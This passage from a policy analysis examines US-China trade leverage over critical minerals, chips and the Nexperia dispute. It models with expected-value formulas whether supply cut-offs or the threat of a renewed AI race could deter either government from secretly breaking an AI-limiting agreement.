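The truce delivered less than the White House had announced. In *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), the White House said China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on critical minerals. According to Fortune (2025), China was to do this by issuing general licenses for American users and their suppliers. But the ordinary licensing rules stayed in force, and China could still decide how quickly to approve shipments. On November 6, 2026, American officials told Beijing that it must immediately carry out its commitments on rare earths, according to AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026). The Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網 mentions a think-tank estimate that Chinese rare-earth exports to the United States had fallen by 75 percent in the year after Busan. If that is roughly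 right, China was still pressuring the United States without openly breaking the truce.

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the United States and China had extended their truce from November 10 to January 10, 2027 (ChinaTechNews, *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026). China extended its pause on the October 2025 controls to match (Fitzgerald, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, 2026). On November 24, it also extended its suspension of the December 2024 minerals ban until January 27, but its separate ban on supplying the American military remains (Voice of America, *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). On November 25, the United States announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on China over its excess manufacturing capacity. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit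 in Miami in December.

China extended its suspension of the minerals ban even though the United States had tightened its chip controls about a week earlier. China's Commerce Ministry said the new American rules violated understandings between the two countries' leaders and warned of countermeasures, but by late November China had taken none. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told Bloomberg that Beijing was keeping a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further. Beijing's mineral controls had won concessions in 2025, but the threat of reviving them didn't stop Washington from imposing new chip restrictions a year later.

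### Nexperia

In the fall of 2025, China also used a supply cut-off against the Netherlands. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips that often cost only a few cents. Carmakers put hundreds in every vehicle. On September 30, the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law on scarce goods to give himself the power to block Nexperia's major decisions. According to an Economist article republished in Mint, he wanted to stop the company from moving operations to China. An Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, in early October.

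Wingtech was on a US blacklist, so the new American ownership rule also covered Nexperia. Court documents showed that in June, before the Dutch government intervened, American officials had told the Dutch that Zhang would probably have to leave if Nexperia wanted an exemption. The Dutch government said it had acted because of bad management at the company, not American pressure.

On October 4 China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged about 70 percent of the company's chips. Other companies make similar chips, but a carmaker has to test a replacement before using it. By the end of the month Honda had halted a plant in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada, and Volkswagen had warned that it might run short of chips.

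China agreed to let shipments resume as part of the Busan deal, according to TVB News' *White House releases fact sheet with new details on U.S.-China trade deal* (2025). It began exempting chips for civilian use in early November, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on November 19, seven weeks after issuing it. But Nexperia's head office had stopped sending silicon wafers to its Chinese factory, and the two sides of the company remained in dispute. In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered an investigation into the company's management and kept Zhang suspended.

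The Dutch government took a far more drastic step against a Chinese-owned company than it has ever taken against the United States, then backed down when its allies' car plants ran out of parts. China's leverage came from a packaging plant, and packaging is one of the less sophisticated parts of the chip industry. Taiwan has similar leverage over the United States as long as processors made in Arizona have to be flown there for packaging. But Taiwan depends on the United States for protection, so using that leverage would carry a risk that China did not face.

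### Would Chinese pressure deter American tampering?

The events of 2025 are the best evidence so far that a supply cut-off can change American policy. Drezner's sanctions paradox predicts that a government will resist pressure from a likely enemy more stubbornly than from a friend, yet Washington made concessions within about three months. It had other reasons to settle, including the damage from its own tariffs and Nvidia's lobbying for the H20. The concessions were also fairly easy to make, because a president can suspend an export rule and restore it later. Ending a secret AI program would mean giving up the benefits that justified its risk.

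China would have few of an ally's reasons not to retaliate if it caught the United States tampering with chips. It doesn't depend on American protection, and it would want to stop its rival from gaining a lead. But China's many other reasons to withhold minerals complicate this deterrent. It has withheld them over tariffs and chip controls, and it could claim tampering in any such dispute, as it may have done when it accused Nvidia of hiding a backdoor in the H20.

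A threat deters a government only if behaving well makes it less likely that someone carries out the threat. Let x be the chance that the United States loses supplies if it tampers, and y the chance that it loses them anyway. The expected penalty for tampering is then

(x − y) × C

where C is still the cost of a cut-off. The inequality for deterrence used d × a as the value of x and assumed that y was zero. Suppose, with invented figures, that a Chinese cut-off would cost the United States $60 billion, and that the chance is 40 percent if it tampers and 30 percent if it doesn't. Tampering then adds only $6 billion to its expected losses, which wouldn't deter a government that stood to gain $10 billion. If China could convince Washington that the chance without tampering was 5 percent, the same cut-off would add $21 billion.

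China could make such a promise more believable by tying certain mineral licenses to the findings of inspectors it didn't control. But it would have to give up leverage it has found useful in trade disputes, and American officials would need a good reason to believe it had done so.

### Penalties China already bears

By the same formula, Washington has little left to threaten China with. ASML has never been able to ship EUV machines to China, and China can't legally buy Nvidia's best processors or foreign high-bandwidth memory sold separately. If those restrictions stay whether or not China keeps an AI agreement, x and y are equal for that part of the penalty, so it doesn't deter China from breaking the agreement.

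Suppose that losing all foreign chips and tools would cost China $200 billion, but it has already lost $180 billion of that. The United States would be much more willing to punish China than to punish an ally, so assume a 50 percent chance that tampering is convincingly exposed and an 80 percent chance of punishment if it is. The threat to take the remaining $20 billion then adds $8 billion to China's expected losses, which is again less than a $10 billion gain from tampering. If an agreement had first restored supply worth $100 billion to China, it would have $120 billion to lose, and the threat to take all of it would add $48 billion to its expected losses.

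So an offer to restore supply might do more to discourage China from tampering than a threat of further restrictions. One difficulty is that nobody could take back the chips China had already received. Another is that Chinese officials would expect a future president to find a reason to cut them off again. Within about a year of the H20's launch, Washington restricted the chip even though it complied with US export rules, then reversed itself three months later. Chinese officials might also prefer to keep protecting their own chipmakers, as they did when they discouraged companies from buying the H20.

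Renting out computing power would avoid the first difficulty because the chips stay in data centers outside China. A Chinese company could train models on them, but would lose access within a day if the provider closed its account. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented foreign data centers and another 7 percent from smuggled chips. China's dependence on rented computing power would have been unusually good leverage for enforcing an agreement.

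Washington has now restricted that access too. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a rule due to take effect on November 19, 2026, requires a license for advanced chips going to any data center that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 has a little under 16,000 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s, far too few to train a leading model. The rule can also apply to chips a data center already has if it starts renting them to Chinese companies.

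The United States could still reward China for keeping an agreement by granting licenses for rented chips, since the rule requires a license for that business but doesn't ban it. The rule also rescinds the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion and its worldwide controls on AI chips. To withhold Nvidia's chips from an ally, the United States would now presumably have to add that country to the rule's list of destinations that need licenses, which currently includes Malaysia and Brazil.

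China can also retaliate against further penalties. It has new regulations for punishing foreign companies that comply with American export controls, so ASML could face Chinese penalties for obeying the MATCH Act and American ones for defying it. Washington's retreat in 2025 suggests that it would hesitate to provoke another mineral ban. The 80 percent chance of punishment in the example may therefore be too high.

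### How far China is from making its own

| Step | China's position in late 2026 | What self-sufficiency would weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Makes advanced logic chips without EUV, at higher cost and with more faults | A ban on foreign processors |
| High-bandwidth memory | CXMT is trying to catch up, probably about two generations behind | A ban on Korean and American memory |
| Immersion lithography | Relies mostly on ASML's machines and service | The MATCH Act's controls |
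| EUV lithography | A prototype that had made no working chips by late 2025 | The Dutch ban on EUV machines |

SMIC and Huawei use *multi-patterning* to make fine features with ASML's older DUV machines. The wavelength of the light in these machines is too long to print the finest lines in one exposure, so the factory splits a dense pattern into two or more sparser ones and prints them in turn, slightly offset. This takes more machine time, and each pass has to line up almost perfectly with the others. If every additional pass had a 1 percent chance of ruining a chip, 30 additional passes would ruin about 26 percent of the chips.

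Mint reports that Chinese companies have made logic chips below seven nanometers this way, and that some American experts think China could produce millions of the advanced chips it needs. A government can tolerate high costs and wasted wafers if its aim is military. China still needs ASML to service many of the machines involved, which is why the MATCH Act's sponsors want to restrict servicing.

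Memory may be the tighter limit for now. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, reportedly aimed to produce HBM3, a type of stacked memory used in AI chips, in volume in 2026, while Samsung and SK Hynix were moving to the next generation, HBM4. CXMT can make ordinary DRAM on a large scale, although Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron together had 88 percent of the DRAM market in the third quarter of 2026. Stacking memory for AI chips requires other skills and equipment, and China's supplies of imported stacks will run down.

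Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography is the hardest step. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen and was testing it. The Chinese government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028. Most experts consider that unrealistic and think a working machine could be a decade away, though they admit China has moved faster than they expected.

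Each of these advances lowers C, because a threat to withhold memory has little force once China makes enough of its own. But an AI chip depends on every stage of production, so if CXMT caught up tomorrow, China would still be short of good processors. Its vulnerability might therefore fall slowly for years and then quickly when the last major gap closed, which would weaken any AI agreement that relied on supply penalties.

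### When the penalty is that the rival leaves

An agreement between the United States and China may hold without supply penalties. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie model two rival blocs that have agreed to limit AI. Either can secretly break the rules, but once the other finds out, it leaves the agreement too, and both race to build the most powerful AI they can.

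The model assigns a value of 1 to keeping the agreement, which preserves the current balance of power. Winning the race is worth W. Losing it is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe that ruins both sides, such as a great-power war or losing control of the AI. The race ends in catastrophe with probability p. If it doesn't, the bloc that defected first wins with probability q. Neither side gains by defecting if

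W × (1 − p) × q < 1

Aarne and Petrie assume that winning is worth at most 1.5 times the balance of power and that the chance of catastrophe is at least 10 percent. The agreement is then stable if the first defector's chance of winning is below 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or about 74 percent. Their main text rounds this to 75 percent and misprints the 1.5 as a minimum. They base the 10 percent partly on a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The risk from an uncoordinated race would presumably be higher than that overall figure.

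The result depends heavily on how much a government wants to win. This table gives the highest chance of winning at which defection still doesn't pay:

| Value of winning (W) | Catastrophe 5% likely | Catastrophe 10% likely | Catastrophe 30% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 84% | 89% | Any |
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 71% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 48% |

If the blocs are evenly matched, the first to defect should have at least an even chance of winning, so the agreement fails everywhere in the bottom row. Aarne and Petrie note that W could be from 2 to 10 if governments valued additional territory and resources as much as what they already have. They consider 1.5 a reasonable compromise, but this is a judgment about what leaders want. A leader who expects AI to determine the course of the next century might choose a much higher number.

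A high enough risk of catastrophe makes defection unattractive even for a bloc that is certain to win. Aarne and Petrie give the threshold for that risk as 1/W, but it should be 1 − 1/W. When W is 1.5, a 34 percent chance of catastrophe would be enough, about half the 67 percent their formula implies.

The penalty in this model doesn't depend on allies. China could leave the agreement once it was convinced that American firmware had been altered, without having to persuade Dutch ministers or wait for Taiwan to risk TSMC. Leaving would also be in its own interest, since staying would mean obeying limits while its rival raced ahead. There is no volunteer's dilemma because nobody else can leave on China's behalf.

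Much depends on how quickly the rival can respond. If the agreement only verifies what chips do, the other side can start racing as soon as it detects a violation, which keeps q close to one half. If the chips themselves enforce the rules, a defector that got around the safeguards could race while its rival's chips were still locked. Aarne and Petrie therefore think a verification agreement would probably be more stable.

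This creates a problem for the American strategy of denying chips to China. The threat to resume racing works only if the rival could win, and Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. Under Aarne and Petrie's figures, the agreement would be unstable for Washington if that lead gave it an 85 percent chance of winning a race. Chinese self-sufficiency would weaken American supply penalties but strengthen China's threat to leave an agreement. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker side could offer the leader concessions to make staying worth more than 1, but they don't say which concessions would be enough.

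They also admit that losing to a rival is probably better than nuclear war or extinction. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74 percent threshold would fall to about 68 percent. A more serious weakness is that every violation in the model ends the agreement. China might well leave if it discovered a secret American training run, but it probably wouldn't restart a race that could kill everyone because a few hundred chips had underreported their computation. Washington could anticipate this and keep its violations small.
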